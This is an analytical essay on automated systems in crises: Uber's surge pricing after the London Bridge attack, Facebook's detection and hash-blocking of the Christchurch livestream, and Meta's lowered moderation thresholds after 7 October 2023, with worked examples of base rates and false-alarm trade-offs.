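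A monitor that checked accuracy would therefore probably have detected no problem. A monitor for unusual demand might have sent an alert, but a large concert would also trigger it. Retraining would not have solved the problem either. A model trained on data from that night might get better at predicting demand after an attack, and could then raise fares sooner. The software needed information about why people wanted to leave and a rule for how to respond.

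The attack may have affected the accuracy of surge pricing, which depends on how people respond to a higher fare. Someone in danger is less likely to wait for a lower fare, and a frightened driver may refuse to come at any price. If so, the fare would have to rise further than usual to balance the same shortage. This change in how people respond would be a form of concept drift. The reports from London contain no data to test this, and the objection to the fares would apply whether or not it happened.

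### Does surge pricing bring help or send drivers into danger?

Uber had already defended surge pricing during an emergency in December 2014, when a gunman took hostages in a Sydney café and fares rose for people leaving the business district. A spokesperson told CNNMoney (2014) that surge pricing remained in place only to encourage more drivers to pick up passengers from the area. After a bombing in New York's Chelsea district, Fortune (2016) similarly argued that drivers are unlikely to head towards a terror scene without a financial incentive.

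Research on ordinary days supports part of this argument. In *On the Relocation Behaviour of Ride-sourcing Drivers*, Ashkrof and Correia (2022) presented hypothetical choices to 576 US drivers and found that surge pricing made them significantly more willing to go to an area, though distance discouraged them. *Understanding working time and relocation choices of ridehailing drivers* (2024) modelled the effect of adding $16 to the surge price in a driver's current neighbourhood. The share of drivers who kept working rose by 19%, and among those, 40% more stayed in the same neighbourhood. The same increase in a nearby neighbourhood had a smaller effect.

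In these results, surge pricing works best on drivers who are already close, so in an attack it would mainly encourage the drivers nearest the danger to stay there. The Chief Coroner found that the emergency services at London Bridge did not know for some hours whether there were more attackers, other targets or explosives. Uber's map showed drivers where fares were high, but not where it was safe to go.

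Higher fares are also less useful for managing demand in an attack. In the earlier example, 40 people dropped out when the fare doubled. They could wait and try again later if they were leaving a concert, but after an attack they would still be on the street. At London Bridge, the nearby Underground stations were also shut.

Uber's best evidence that suspending surge pricing does harm comes from Las Vegas. Uber says that a ban on surge pricing during the COVID-19 emergency in 2020 made rides so unreliable that the governor created an exemption. The company has an interest in that conclusion, and many drivers had other reasons to stay home during the pandemic. The case shows that a long suspension can be harmful, but it is weak evidence about one that lasts a few hours.

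Uber could also raise drivers' pay without raising fares. *Driver Surge Maps for Supply Rebalancing with Downstream Matching* (2026) notes that rider prices mainly regulate demand, while driver bonuses influence where and whether drivers work. In the example, Uber could pay the ten extra drivers a bonus and provide 60 rides at the normal fare. Limiting the bonus to pickups outside the police cordon would reduce the danger to drivers. Bonuses can provide much of the benefit of surge pricing, which weakens the case for leaving it on during a short emergency.

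### How wide should the suspension be?

If Uber suspends surge pricing only near an attack and fares just outside that area are high, drivers have a reason to leave the place where people most need them. Uber had this arrangement in London between 22:50 and 23:40. The higher fares probably also affected people who had walked out of the suspended area before requesting a car.

A citywide suspension removes that incentive, but riders on the other side of the city may wait longer because fewer drivers are working. The harm is modest if the suspension lasts an hour or two, and in the first hour nobody knows where the danger ends. Police later found a phone in the attackers' van with directions to Oxford Street, in another part of central London. It therefore makes sense to start with a large area and shrink it as the facts become clearer, whereas Uber started with a small area and expanded it.

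Uber took a middle course after a gunman shot people at a Brooklyn subway station in April 2022. It turned off surge pricing in the surrounding neighbourhood and capped prices in the rest of New York, according to *Uber and Lyft halt surge pricing after New York City shooting* (Davalos, 2022). A cap lets fares rise to a fixed limit, which gives drivers outside the neighbourhood some reason to keep working and reduces the difference in fares at its boundary.

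### What should trigger it?

An operator could wait for an official declaration. *Severe Weather Update* (Lori, 2015) describes Uber capping fares in Virginia because the state had declared an emergency before heavy snow. Waiting works for storms, which forecasters can predict, but it is much too slow for an attack. Even the first formal statement on the London police website came almost six hours after the first call.

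Emergency calls are the fastest signal, but the first caller at London Bridge reported a road collision, and no company should suspend surge pricing for every crash. The police warning at 22:28 was a better trigger. If Uber had acted on it within five minutes, it would have suspended surge pricing 17 minutes earlier than it did. A sudden rise in ride requests could also prompt an employee to check the news for that district, although the software could not identify the cause from the rise alone.

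Uber has sometimes been faster. Digital Trends reports that the Chelsea bomb exploded at about 21:30 and that Uber announced the end of surge pricing in the area at 21:46. Some riders still complained of high fares up to three hours afterwards. The 21:46 time comes from a dated public post, so it is better evidence than the times Uber supplied for London. In September 2017, fares rose again after a bomb went off on a train at Parsons Green in London. Uber promised refunds and turned off surge pricing, and told International Business Times that turning it off usually takes a few minutes.

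An automatic trigger might have helped during the Brooklyn shooting. Davalos reports that fares spiked after the city had sent emergency alerts telling people to avoid the area. Software that received those alerts could have temporarily capped fares before the spike, and staff could then have extended or lifted the cap. A false alarm would make some riders wait longer, but avoiding high fares during a real attack is worth that delay.

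### Emergency price caps

New York law bans "unconscionably excessive prices" during "abnormal disruptions of the market", according to VentureBeat. Fox Business' *Car Service Uber, New York AG Reach Deal on Emergency Pricing* traces the law to rising heating oil prices in the late 1970s. The state's attorney general had criticised Uber's fares, which rose sharply during Hurricane Sandy. In July 2014, he and Uber reached a three-year agreement on how to apply the law to surge pricing. *Emergency in New York?* (Snyder, 2014) reports that Uber planned a similar policy for the whole country.

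According to Associated Press' *NY reaches price limit deal with car service Uber* (2014), Uber's prices during a disruption had to stay within the range from the preceding 60 days, excluding the three highest. For example, if the highest daily multiples in that period were 4.0, 3.5, 3.1 and 2.8, the cap would be 2.8, which would have allowed the 2.1 surge that angered a rider in London. Lyft, a rival, chose a stricter limit of double the usual price for a snowstorm in January 2015 (Fortune, 2015).

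The formula prevents extreme fares but still gives drivers an incentive to work, which suits a snowstorm that lasts for days. It does less for people escaping an attack, who may object to paying even double. It also takes effect only after someone decides that a disruption has begun, so the delay remains. A permanent ceiling would apply from the first minute, but it would also limit fares on New Year's Eve, when Uber has a better case for raising them.

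### Uber's policy since London

The Sydney siege had already led Uber to promise a worldwide policy. In *An Apology*, Curran (2014) called the failure to stop surge pricing immediately "the wrong decision" and said Uber had refunded the higher fares. The company also suspended surge pricing after the Westminster and Manchester attacks of 2017. But its local teams still made these decisions, and Hawkins reports in *Uber is overhauling the way it responds to emergencies and natural disasters* that Uber applied its policy unevenly.

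In September 2018 Uber moved decisions about capping prices to a single security centre near Washington. Engadget's *Uber pledges to cap trip pricing during major emergencies* (2018) says the centre monitored conditions around the clock and riders could report an emergency through the app. Carla Gray, Uber's head of physical security, told Hawkins that staff considered information from local authorities, the danger to people nearby and how reliable the reports were. They had capped prices in "probably over 20 incidents" in the previous week, including a fire in Calcutta and a report of a gunman in Maryland. At that rate, a staffed centre can handle each case individually, without relying on a local manager to see the news on a Saturday night.

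Uber now has four regional centres, and says it "may immediately cap trip pricing in the area" when one of them determines that a major emergency may have occurred. The software still raises fares automatically, and staff decide when to limit them. The word "may" leaves Uber free not to act, and the policy mentions only a cap, whereas Uber suspended surge pricing entirely in 2017. Staff should be able to act faster than they did in London because they need only suspect an emergency, but Uber does not say how long they usually take. In Brooklyn, about three and a half years after the change, fares still rose before anyone stopped them.

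## Facebook's violence detection after the Christchurch attack

On 15 March 2019 a gunman killed 51 people at two mosques in Christchurch, New Zealand, and broadcast one of the attacks on Facebook Live from a camera on his helmet. Facebook's software had the reasonable objective of finding violent broadcasts quickly, but it did not recognise this one as violent. Uber's software in London had failed differently, because it measured demand correctly but had the wrong objective for an emergency. Facebook had to block copies of the video within hours, and over the following months it also tried to retrain its software to recognise a kind of event for which it had almost no examples.

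### A 17-minute broadcast that nobody reported

The video lasted 16 minutes and 55 seconds, according to the Classification Office's *Christchurch Mosque Attack Livestream classification decision* (2019). It shows the gunman driving to the mosque before the attack, so part of it contained no violence to detect.

Facebook used a classifier, a model that sorts items into categories, to score videos for graphic violence. According to internal documents that former employee Frances Haugen later leaked, the attack video scored 0.11, below the 0.65 required for intervention. One of the documents, a 22-page review from June 2019 described in Gizmodo's *How the 2019 Christchurch Massacre Changed Facebook Forever*, says Facebook's systems could detect violations only after five minutes of broadcast. The low score was a bigger problem than this delay, which can't explain the failure because the broadcast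 continued for another 12 minutes.

In *A Further Update on New Zealand Terrorist Attack*, Rosen, a Facebook vice president, wrote that the live broadcast had fewer than 200 views and that nobody reported it as it aired. The first report came 12 minutes after it ended. Facebook prioritized reports about live videos, but once a broadcast had ended, it prioritized only reports of suicide. The viewer who reported this video chose a different category, so the report went through a different procedure. Facebook removed the video within minutes of hearing from the New Zealand police, after about 4,000 views. By then, a user of the message board 8chan had posted a link to a copy.

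In the first 24 hours, Facebook blocked more than 1.2 million copies of the attack video at upload, before anyone could see them, and removed about 300,000 others after people had posted them. The blocked copies were about 80% of those it found. The true share is lower if Facebook missed any copies, because the total excludes them. Rosen does not say how many people watched the 300,000 that got through.

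### Too few examples and too many look-alikes

Rosen explains that a classifier needs many thousands of training examples. Facebook had enough for nudity and terrorist propaganda, but attacks filmed by the attacker are rare. According to NDTV, Neil Potts, Facebook's public policy director, told British lawmakers that such footage "was a type of video we had not seen before". Facebook's *Combating Hate and Extremism* (2019) says more cautiously that the company did not have enough of it to train its software effectively.

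This is close to pure covariate shift. Anyone watching the video would have called it violent, then or a year earlier, but the camera angle was unusual. A classifier trained mostly on violence filmed by bystanders may depend on details that a helmet camera does not record, such as a full view of the person holding the gun.

Video games made the problem harder because many shooting games show the same view over the barrel of a gun, and people often stream themselves playing. Rosen warned that if the software flagged thousands of these streams, Facebook's reviewers could miss a real attack.

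### 10,000 false alarms for each attack

If the video scored 0.11, Facebook could have caught it by lowering the threshold from 0.65 to 0.11. That would probably have been impractical, as an example with invented numbers shows.

Suppose one live stream in ten million shows an attack, and a classifier detects every attack but wrongly flags 0.1% of harmless streams. Out of ten million streams, it would produce one correct alarm and about 10,000 false ones. The table shows how far the false alarm rate would have to fall.

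| Harmless streams wrongly flagged | False alarms for each attack | Precision |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 10,000 | 0.01% |
| 0.01% | 1,000 | 0.1% |
| 0.001% | 100 | 1% |
| 0.0001% | 10 | 9% |

Even in the last row, where the classifier wrongly flags one harmless stream in a million, ten out of eleven alarms are false. When an event is rare enough, most alarms from even a very accurate detector are false, which is called the base-rate problem.

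The illustration's rate of one attack per ten million broadcasts is probably too high. Rosen says Facebook carried millions of live broadcasts a day. At two million a day, that rate would mean an attack every five days. If there were one attack a year instead, a false-alarm rate of 0.1% would produce 730,000 false alarms for each attack.

The harm from false alarms depends on what happens after each one. If each check takes a minute, 2,000 false alarms a day add up to 33 hours of work, which is little for a company with about 15,000 content reviewers. But reviewers who see hundreds of thousands of harmless streams before a real attack may dismiss the real one out of habit. If the software ended flagged broadcasts automatically, it would cut off 2,000 innocent people a day. Low precision is therefore easier to accept when a person makes the final decision than when software removes content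 by itself. Meta, Facebook's parent company, allowed such automatic removal under the lower thresholds it set after 7 October 2023.

Live video also gives the classifier many chances to raise a false alarm. If it checks a 20-minute stream every ten seconds, it makes 120 checks. With a false-alarm rate of 0.1% per check and independent errors, about 11% of harmless streams would set off at least one alarm. The real share would be lower because consecutive seconds of a video look alike, but a low rate per check can still be too high over a whole broadcast.

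### Why Facebook didn't suspend anything

Suspending the classifier would have achieved nothing, because it had failed by missing an attack. Without it, Facebook would have missed other harmful broadcasts too. By contrast, suspending an alert that produces too many false alarms at least gives staff some relief.

Facebook could have suspended its live broadcasting feature, but to stop this video it would have had to learn of the attack within 17 minutes. A later suspension would not have stopped people uploading copies as ordinary videos. Some critics proposed a permanent delay, like the one some television stations use. Rosen replied that there were too many broadcasts for a delay to help, and that it would delay viewers' reports and any call to the emergency services. The second argument is stronger. A delay is useful only if someone or something can detect the attack during it, and both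 the software and the viewers failed to detect the Christchurch attack.

Facebook instead made smaller changes that did not depend on retraining. According to Gizmodo, it let viewers report violence or terrorism in a live video with one click. It also introduced a "one-strike" rule, a 30-day ban on broadcasting for anyone caught posting especially serious material. Previously, people lost access only if they broke a rule during a live broadcast. The new rule can stop an attacker only if Facebook has already caught that person breaking a rule.

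### Blocking copies with digital fingerprints

Facebook used matching, a fallback that needs no retraining, to block copies of the attack video. Once a reviewer has identified a video, software converts it into a hash, a string of numbers that identifies it. Engineers design these hashes so that similar-looking videos get similar numbers. The software then compares the hash of each new upload with a list of banned hashes and blocks the upload if it is close enough to one of them.

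Hash matching can start with one confirmed copy of a video, and a ban on the video can take effect as soon as its hash is on the list. But matching only finds videos that someone has already identified, so it could not have detected the original broadcast.

Hash matching can also miss edited copies. Any change to the picture may alter the hash, and a large enough change prevents the software from matching the copy to the original. Rosen says some people edited the Christchurch video to avoid detection, while others altered it by accident, for example by filming a television with a phone. Facebook found and blocked more than 800 visually distinct versions. It also began matching the soundtrack, which can stay the same when the picture changes.

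Engineers could make the software match videos that differ more from the original, but it would then block more unrelated videos. Facebook simplified the decision by banning the footage in every context, even short excerpts in news reports, so the software did not have to account for why someone had posted it.

A year later, the Tech Transparency Project's *Broken Promises* identified eight clips of the attack still on Facebook. Two had a warning about violent or graphic content. Facebook had apparently recognised that these two were graphic but left them up, so detection was not the only problem. Eight clips are few compared with the 4.5 million items Facebook said it had removed, though the group may have missed others.

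The video also spread to other companies' sites. ITPro's *Facebook offers insight into how the NZ shooter video spread* (2019) reports that Facebook shared its 800 versions with members of the Global Internet Forum to Counter Terrorism (GIFCT), an industry group. GIFCT then turned this improvised response into a formal procedure. GIFCT's *Content Incident Protocol* sets four conditions for starting it:

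- There has been a terrorist, violent extremist or mass violence event.
- The attacker or an accomplice streamed or recorded video of it.
- The video shows murder or attempted murder.
- People are sharing it on members' platforms, or so widely elsewhere that it will almost certainly reach them.

GIFCT's board makes the decision, and members then add hashes to a shared database. Each company applies its own rules to the matches. The first company has to find the video without help, but the procedure saves the others from having to find it themselves.

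### Retraining on police footage

Facebook had too few videos of real attacks to train a classifier, so it looked for similar footage. London's Metropolitan Police agreed to film its firearms training with body cameras. Counter Terrorism Policing's *Firearms Officers Film Training For Counter Terrorism Initiative* says the officers trained on land, public transport and water, and that the videos would show a "shooter" perspective in a wide range of situations. The police also planned to give the footage to the Home Office, the UK's interior ministry, so that other technology companies could use it. Facebook sought similar material from police in the United States. The leaked review also lists military videos and "recreational shootings and simulations".

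Before training, engineers label each video as an attack or as harmless. If every video with a gun in the foreground is labelled an attack, the classifier can score well by detecting guns, and it will then flag every shooting game. When games and films are included and labelled as harmless, the classifier has to learn other differences. Facebook said it wanted to avoid flagging either. The recreational shootings and simulations may also have served as harmless examples, but Gizmodo does not report how Facebook labelled them.

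According to the leaked review, Facebook could flag footage of a live-streamed shooting in about 12 seconds after the retraining, compared with five minutes previously. But the two figures may not measure the same thing. Five minutes appears to be how far into a broadcast detection could begin, while 12 seconds seems to be the time needed to recognise a shooting.

Gizmodo's account of the claim also gives no false-alarm rate. Engineers can make almost any detector faster by lowering its threshold, but it will then raise more false alarms. Without the false-alarm rate, the 12-second figure isn't enough to judge the classifier, which would be useless if it flagged every shooting game.

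### Would it recognise the next attack?

A classifier can do well on police training videos without learning to recognise violence. Officers move in practised ways, they may train repeatedly at the same sites, and their body cameras may all produce a similar picture. If most of the "attack" examples share such features, the classifier may learn to recognise those instead. Engineers normally test a model on examples they kept out of training, but if those examples come from the same police exercises, they share the same features and the test will not reveal the problem.

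Testing the classifier on the Christchurch video would help a little, but the video shows only one attack, and Facebook designed the repair with that attack in mind. Even detecting several new attacks would be weak evidence that the repair worked. A classifier that detects only 37% of attacks would still have about a 5% chance of detecting all of the next three, so three successes would be compatible with a classifier that misses more than half of all attacks.

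The next attacker may also film differently, for example in the dark or with a phone in one hand. Substitute footage can prepare a classifier for some of these variations if engineers anticipate them. It was worth collecting because the alternative was to keep a classifier that had already failed. But good results on that footage only show that the classifier can recognise similar attacks.

Gizmodo lists three later cases on Facebook Live. The software did not flag the killing of David Dorn, a retired police chief, in 2020, or a man who livestreamed the shooting of his girlfriend a few months later. In August 2021 a man broadcast a bomb threat for hours. These cases differed from Christchurch, so they do not disprove the 12-second claim, but they show that software that recognises one kind of violence can miss others. Neither Facebook nor Gizmodo describes a real attack that the retrained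 classifier caught.

### The attacks in Halle and Buffalo

In October 2019 a gunman livestreamed his attack on a synagogue in Halle, Germany. In May 2022 another livestreamed an attack on a supermarket in Buffalo, New York, in which he killed ten people. Both used Twitch, a streaming site owned by Amazon, so neither attack tested Facebook's classifier on a live broadcast. The Buffalo gunman had considered Facebook, according to *The Buffalo Attack* (2022), a report by the UK communications regulator Ofcom. He said he chose Twitch partly because people could watch it without an account.

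Twitch reacted much faster than Facebook had. The Root, citing the New York attorney general's report, says the stream ran for 24 minutes, mostly while the gunman was driving, and that Twitch stopped it about two minutes after he shot the first person. At most 28 people watched any of it live. This is good evidence that a company can stop an attack stream quickly, but it does not show that software trained on substitute footage was the reason. Ofcom emphasises that viewers' reports are still important for livestreams.

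Copies still reached millions of people, even though the stream showed less than two minutes of the attack and had only a handful of viewers. A single viewer can record a stream and post it elsewhere. Cutting detection time from minutes to seconds therefore reduces what the live audience sees and may help the police, but it doesn't necessarily stop the video from spreading.

GIFCT used its protocol after the Halle attack and again after the Buffalo attack. GIFCT's *Incident Response* (2022) reports that members added about 870 visually distinct items (roughly 740 images and 130 videos) to the database in just over a day. The count indicates how much work remains after the first match, but GIFCT warns that it does not measure how often people shared or watched the items.

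Links were another weakness, because a post that links to a video on an outside site contains no video for the software to match. Verdict reports that Facebook left up a link to a copy of the Buffalo video for more than 10 hours. GIFCT had already announced plans to add hashes of web addresses to its database, but the hashes were not ready when the attack happened.

### The position in 2025 and 2026

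In September 2025 GIFCT replaced its protocol with a broader system. *The Incident Response Framework* distinguishes between material the attacker produced as part of the attack, the attacker's wider online presence, and events where the facts are still unclear. During the review before the change, GIFCT recorded widespread concern about AI-generated content around terrorist attacks. A new fake would have no hash in the database, and a classifier that works correctly could still give a realistic fake a high score.

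Ofcom's *Pushing platforms to go further* (2025) proposes stronger rules under which companies would stop terrorism content at its source and prevent illegal content from going viral. BBC's *Tech firms face demands to stop illegal content going viral* says the proposals would also give viewers a way to report livestreams that show physical harm. Facebook had simplified its own reporting for the same purpose after Christchurch.

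Companies now share hashes more often after attacks. GIFCT's *Incident Response Activity* lists seven responses to attackers' own material in 2026 up to 2 October. GIFCT added two more that month, for attacks in Umhlali, South Africa, and Kuching, Malaysia. It recorded eleven between October 2019 and May 2025 under the two comparable categories of its old system. Attacks of this kind may have become more common, but GIFCT has also changed its criteria and may be finding more cases.

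The Umhlali response lasted about 25 hours, and members added about four distinct items, according to GIFCT's *Incident Response* (2026). They added 870 after Buffalo. The difference could be due to faster blocking or to a lack of interest in copying the material.

Retraining Facebook's classifier could not have enabled it to detect the live video of the May 2026 attack on the Islamic Center of San Diego, because the gunmen showed the attack on a private video call over Signal, an encrypted messaging app. The two gunmen, who called themselves "sons" of the Christchurch attacker, killed three people. CBS News' *Several people watched San Diego attack live on video calls, recordings show* found that one participant had pointed a second phone at the call so that someone on Discord, a chat service, could watch and record it. The recording later circulated online, where companies could match copies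 of it. One viewer urged another to call the police, but CBS News could not establish whether anyone did.

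## Meta's automatic removal thresholds after 7 October 2023

Facebook's classifier gave the video of the Christchurch attack a score far below the level required for intervention. In October 2023, after the Hamas-led attack on Israel on the 7th and the start of the war in Gaza, Meta kept its classifiers running on Facebook and Instagram but lowered the score required for automatic action. The change was quick to make, but it made wrongful removals more likely, and Meta did not say when it would end.

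### Why Meta lowered its thresholds

The attackers killed about 1,200 people and took about 240 hostages. In the three days that followed, Meta removed or marked as disturbing more than 795,000 items. UPI (2023) reports that the daily rate was over seven times that of the previous two months. If Meta had suspended its classifiers, human reviewers would have had to find these posts themselves.

Meta told the Oversight Board, an outside body it created to review its content decisions, that it lowered its removal thresholds to put safety first. A lower threshold catches more posts that break the rules when the classifier is unsure and too few people are available to check. Meta could have sent the uncertain posts to reviewers instead of removing them automatically, which would have caused fewer mistakes, but that requires enough people who read Arabic and Hebrew. Meta (2024) says it added moderators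 for Hebrew after the attack.

### Which threshold applied where

The best-known figures come from an October 2023 Wall Street Journal report and concern Instagram comments. *How Meta’s platforms normalize anti-Palestinian racism* (Shtaya, 2023) describes their scope most clearly. Meta's systems normally acted on a comment only if they rated it at least 80% likely to break the rules. Meta lowered this threshold to 40% in Israel, Lebanon, Syria, Egypt and the Palestinian territories, and then to 25% in the Palestinian territories alone.

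Ynetnews' *Meta struggles to police rules amid Israel-Gaza war*, which retells the Journal's story, says the cut to 40% worked in the other four places, but violent content kept coming from the Palestinian territories. A Meta spokesperson said more comments there broke the rules, so the company needed a lower threshold to match its results elsewhere.

The Oversight Board describes a wider change but gives no percentages. According to its announcement and its two decisions, Meta lowered its thresholds for violent and graphic content, hate speech, violence and incitement, and bullying and harassment.

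| What Meta changed | Where | Required confidence |
|---|---|---|
| Action on Instagram comments | Israel, Lebanon, Syria, Egypt, Palestinian territories | From 80% to 40% |
| Action on Instagram comments, later step | Palestinian territories only | From 40% to 25% |
| Automatic removal under four content policies | Israel and Gaza, all languages | Lowered, no figure given |

The 25% figure is therefore not evidence about videos or Facebook posts. According to L'Orient Today, Meta also lowered the threshold at which it stopped recommending a post. A post that is no longer recommended reaches fewer people but stays online.

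Shtaya writes that Meta removed the comments, but Instagram only hid some comments during these weeks. The Intercept's *Instagram Hid a Comment. It Was Just Three Palestinian Flag Emojis* (2023) describes hidden comments that moved to the bottom of the list, where users had to click to see them. Meta said it hid the flag only in "offensive" contexts and had no special rule for it. The Intercept does not show that the lower threshold was the cause, but a classifier that acts at only 25% confidence is more likely to make this kind of mistake.

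### What a lower threshold costs

If a classifier's scores are accurate, one in four comments that score 25% breaks the rules. Removing all four makes sense only if leaving up the one violation would do more harm than wrongly removing the other three. At 80%, four in five comments break the rules, so the threshold implies that one wrongful removal is as bad as four missed violations. By this reasoning, lowering the threshold from 80% to 25% reduced the weight of a wrongful removal, relative to a missed violation, by a factor of 12.

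The next table shows the effect on 10,000 comments, of which 1,000 break the rules. All the numbers are invented. One classifier is accurate in the language of the comments, and the other often makes mistakes in it.

| Classifier | Threshold | Violations removed | Violations missed | Harmless comments removed | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stronger | 80% | 400 | 600 | 50 | 89% |
| Stronger | 40% | 700 | 300 | 250 | 74% |
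| Stronger | 25% | 860 | 140 | 590 | 59% |
| Weaker | 80% | 220 | 780 | 80 | 73% |
| Weaker | 40% | 450 | 550 | 550 | 45% |
| Weaker | 25% | 660 | 340 | 1,340 | 33% |

For the stronger classifier, lowering the threshold from 80% to 40% removes 300 more violations and 200 more harmless comments, which many people would accept in an emergency. Lowering it again to 25% is a worse trade-off, because it removes 160 more violations but 340 more harmless comments. For the weaker classifier, this second reduction removes nearly four harmless comments for each extra violation, because that classifier gives similar scores to hostile and harmless comments.

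A company that looks only at the violations it misses will also be tempted to lower the threshold furthest where its classifier is weakest. In the example, the weaker classifier at 25% misses about as many violations as the stronger one at 40%, but it removes more than five times as many harmless comments. This may be what happened in the Palestinian territories. Meta says more comments there broke the rules, but a weaker classifier would also have left more violations online. Telling the two explanations apart would require error rates for each place, which Meta's statements don't include.

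### Palestinian Arabic and Hebrew

Business for Social Responsibility (BSR), a consultancy Meta had hired to examine its moderation during the violence of May 2021, reported in 2022 that Meta's Arabic classifiers were probably less accurate for Palestinian Arabic than for other dialects. The Intercept (2022) adds that Meta then had no equivalent classifier for hostile speech in Hebrew.

Meta built a Hebrew-language classifier after the audit. But the Wall Street Journal reported that Meta was not using it on Instagram comments in October 2023 because it had too little data, so lowering the classifier's threshold would have had no effect on those comments. Facebook had a similar shortage of data on attack videos before Christchurch. Meta also has classifiers that don't depend on language, which may be how the 40% threshold still had an effect in Israel. 7amleh, a Palestinian digital rights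 group, told The Intercept that it had received hundreds of reports of incitement in Hebrew.

The BBC's *How Facebook restricted news in Palestinian territories* cites leaked messages from the time in which a Meta engineer worried that the Instagram change could be "introducing a new bias into the system against Palestinian users". Meta confirmed the change and said it had been a necessary response to a "spike in hateful content" from the Palestinian territories.

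### When a lower threshold is justified

The best argument for Meta's decision is that a classifier's scores can be too low when rule-breaking comments surge. Suppose the share of comments that break the rules rises from 2% to 10%, while rule-breaking and harmless comments each look the same as before (label shift). By Bayes' rule, the odds that a comment breaks the rules are then about 5.4 times what its score implies, so a comment that scores 40% has a 78% chance of breaking them. Cutting the threshold from 80% to 40% would therefore keep it nearly as strict as before the surge. A comment that scores 25% would have about a 64% chance of breaking the rules.

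This argument holds only if the share of hostile comments rose, not just their number. Ynetnews mentions a five- to tenfold increase in comments, but Sissons (2024), writing as Meta's human rights director in *Meta replies to UN Working Group on business & human rights letter*, says the surge included large volumes of content that broke no rules. Those comments probably also looked different from ordinary ones, because people were now discussing killings, hostages and Hamas. If a classifier gives such words a high score, harmless comments score higher than before and the correction no longer works. The argument makes a brief cut to 40% defensible, but it gives much weaker support for a cut to 25% in a dialect that Meta's classifiers handled badly.

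### The Al-Shifa hospital video

In the second week of November 2023, an Instagram user posted a video of the aftermath of a strike on or near Al-Shifa Hospital in Gaza City. It showed dead or injured people, including children, and the user condemned the attack in the caption. The Oversight Board's *Al-Shifa Hospital* found that Meta's automated systems had removed the post under a rule against visible internal organs. The systems then rejected the user's appeal because the classifier had "a high confidence level" that the video broke the rules, and no person reviewed either decision.

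An appeal decided by the same kind of score is a poor check on the original decision, because the classifier will probably make the same mistake again. After the Board chose the case, Meta concluded that it could not tell whether the video showed internal organs. Meta said that even if it did, the post should have stayed up behind a warning screen because the user had shared it to raise awareness. The Board agreed and overturned the removal. It also noted that Meta's software did not appear able to apply a warning screen to graphic videos whose context condemned the violence.

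The Board says only that the lower threshold "may have" made the error worse. On appeal, classifiers rated the video as violating with high confidence, so they might have removed it under the old threshold too. The Jerusalem Post's *Meta 'inappropriately removed' Hamas kidnapping videos, oversight board finds* goes further than the Board's decisions by blaming the lower thresholds for the removals in both cases.

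### The hostage video

The other case makes that explanation even less likely. About a week after the attack, a Facebook user posted a video of a woman begging her kidnappers not to kill her, and urged people to watch it to understand what had happened. According to the Oversight Board's *Hostages Kidnapped From Israel*, Meta had already added a copy of the video to a matching bank, which is a list of banned videos. Staff had assessed videos before adding them to the bank, but the Board mentions no human review of this user's post before Meta removed it. Matching a post to a video in the bank doesn't depend on a classifier's threshold.

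The removal followed Meta's rules. Once Meta designates an event as a terrorist attack, it bans footage of visible victims being attacked, even when people share it to condemn the attack. Meta said it wanted to protect the hostages' dignity and stop people from using the videos to celebrate Hamas.

But within days, people were posting the same footage for other reasons. Hostages' families shared it to campaign for their relatives' release, and from about 16 October the Israeli government showed compilations to journalists. Others posted it to answer people who denied the attack had happened. This resembles concept drift, because the right decision about the same video had changed. Matching cannot detect such a change. Facebook had avoided this problem after Christchurch by banning footage of that attack in every context.

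Meta made an exception around 20 October, 13 days after the attack. At first it covered only accounts in Meta's "cross-check" programme, whose posts are guaranteed extra human review. Meta limited it this way because it was unsure it had enough reviewers for everyone. It extended the exception to all accounts on 16 November, for new posts only, and announced it publicly on 5 December.

The Board accepted both the original ban and the exception but found that Meta had moved too slowly. It considered a gradual rollout reasonable in principle but objected to the use of cross-check, which Meta had described as a way to prevent mistakes, to give selected users more permissive rules than everyone else. The Board overturned the removal and, as in the Al-Shifa case, criticised Meta for still keeping the restored post out of recommendations.

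### Removing posts without penalties

Meta normally adds a "strike" to a user's account when it removes their content, and repeated strikes can lead to restrictions or suspension. After 7 October it withheld strikes for automatic removals based on the matching banks. Sissons says Meta also removed the most graphic content without strikes, to avoid overly penalizing people who wanted to raise awareness of the war.

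This measure makes sense alongside stricter automatic removal, because a user whose post is wrongly removed loses only that post and not the whole account. But it doesn't help people who needed to see the post. The Board called the measure helpful but insufficient, since footage from ordinary people mattered more in a war where journalists had little access to Gaza.

### Human Rights Watch's criticism

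Human Rights Watch's *Meta’s Broken Promises* (2023) accuses Meta of "systemic" censorship. The organisation asked the public for examples of censorship of any viewpoint on Israel and Palestine, and documented 1,050 cases from October and November 2023. In 1,049 of them, Meta had removed or suppressed peaceful support for Palestine. In more than 300, users could not appeal against a restriction on their account. The report attributes the censorship to heavy reliance on automated tools, Meta's rules on dangerous organisations, inconsistent enforcement and apparent deference to government requests.

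The cases are good evidence that many mistakes occurred. Because people chose to submit them, they cannot show how common mistakes were or whether Meta treated one side worse overall. Human Rights Watch says the distribution of these cases may not match that of all censorship. Most of the posts were in English, and they came from more than 60 countries, so the regional thresholds probably explain only some of the cases.

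In its reply, Meta said that human rights principles had guided its "immediate crisis response measures", according to Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *HRW investigative report finds "systemic censorship" of Palestine content*. Meta later told the BBC that it makes mistakes but that any suggestion of deliberate suppression was "unequivocally false". However, a low removal threshold and a weak classifier can produce biased results without any intent to suppress content.

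### A temporary measure with no end date

Meta told the Board that the lower thresholds were temporary. On 11 December 2023, 65 days after the attack, it had still not returned them to their earlier levels. The Board observed that by the time the Al-Shifa video appeared in November, Meta no longer faced terrorists using social media to broadcast their atrocities, as it had just after 7 October.

The Board had recommended in an earlier case that Meta announce how long exceptions to its rules would last. In the hostage case, the Board could not tell what would end the exception. It also could not tell whether staff had improvised the exception or made it under Meta's Crisis Policy Protocol, introduced in 2022. But the Board made no formal recommendations, and Meta said it would publish no further updates on the case.

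In August 2024 Sissons wrote that Meta tries to keep such measures "time limited" and acknowledged that they can limit harmless content. She listed the changed thresholds among these measures, but the published extracts of her letter include no end date. In December 2024 the BBC reported Meta's statement that it had reversed the policy changes made at the start of the war, again without a date. If that statement covers the thresholds, Meta restored them sometime in the year after 11 December 2023.

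A measure without an end date tends to continue, because whoever ends it may be blamed for the next harmful post. With an expiry date, someone has to justify extending it. Collecting the evidence would take little work. Reviewers could check 200 comments a day that only the lower threshold had caught. If 32% of them broke the rules, as in the example with the stronger classifier, the estimate would be accurate to within about seven percentage points, which is enough to show that most of the additional removals were mistakes.

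### Changes since 2023

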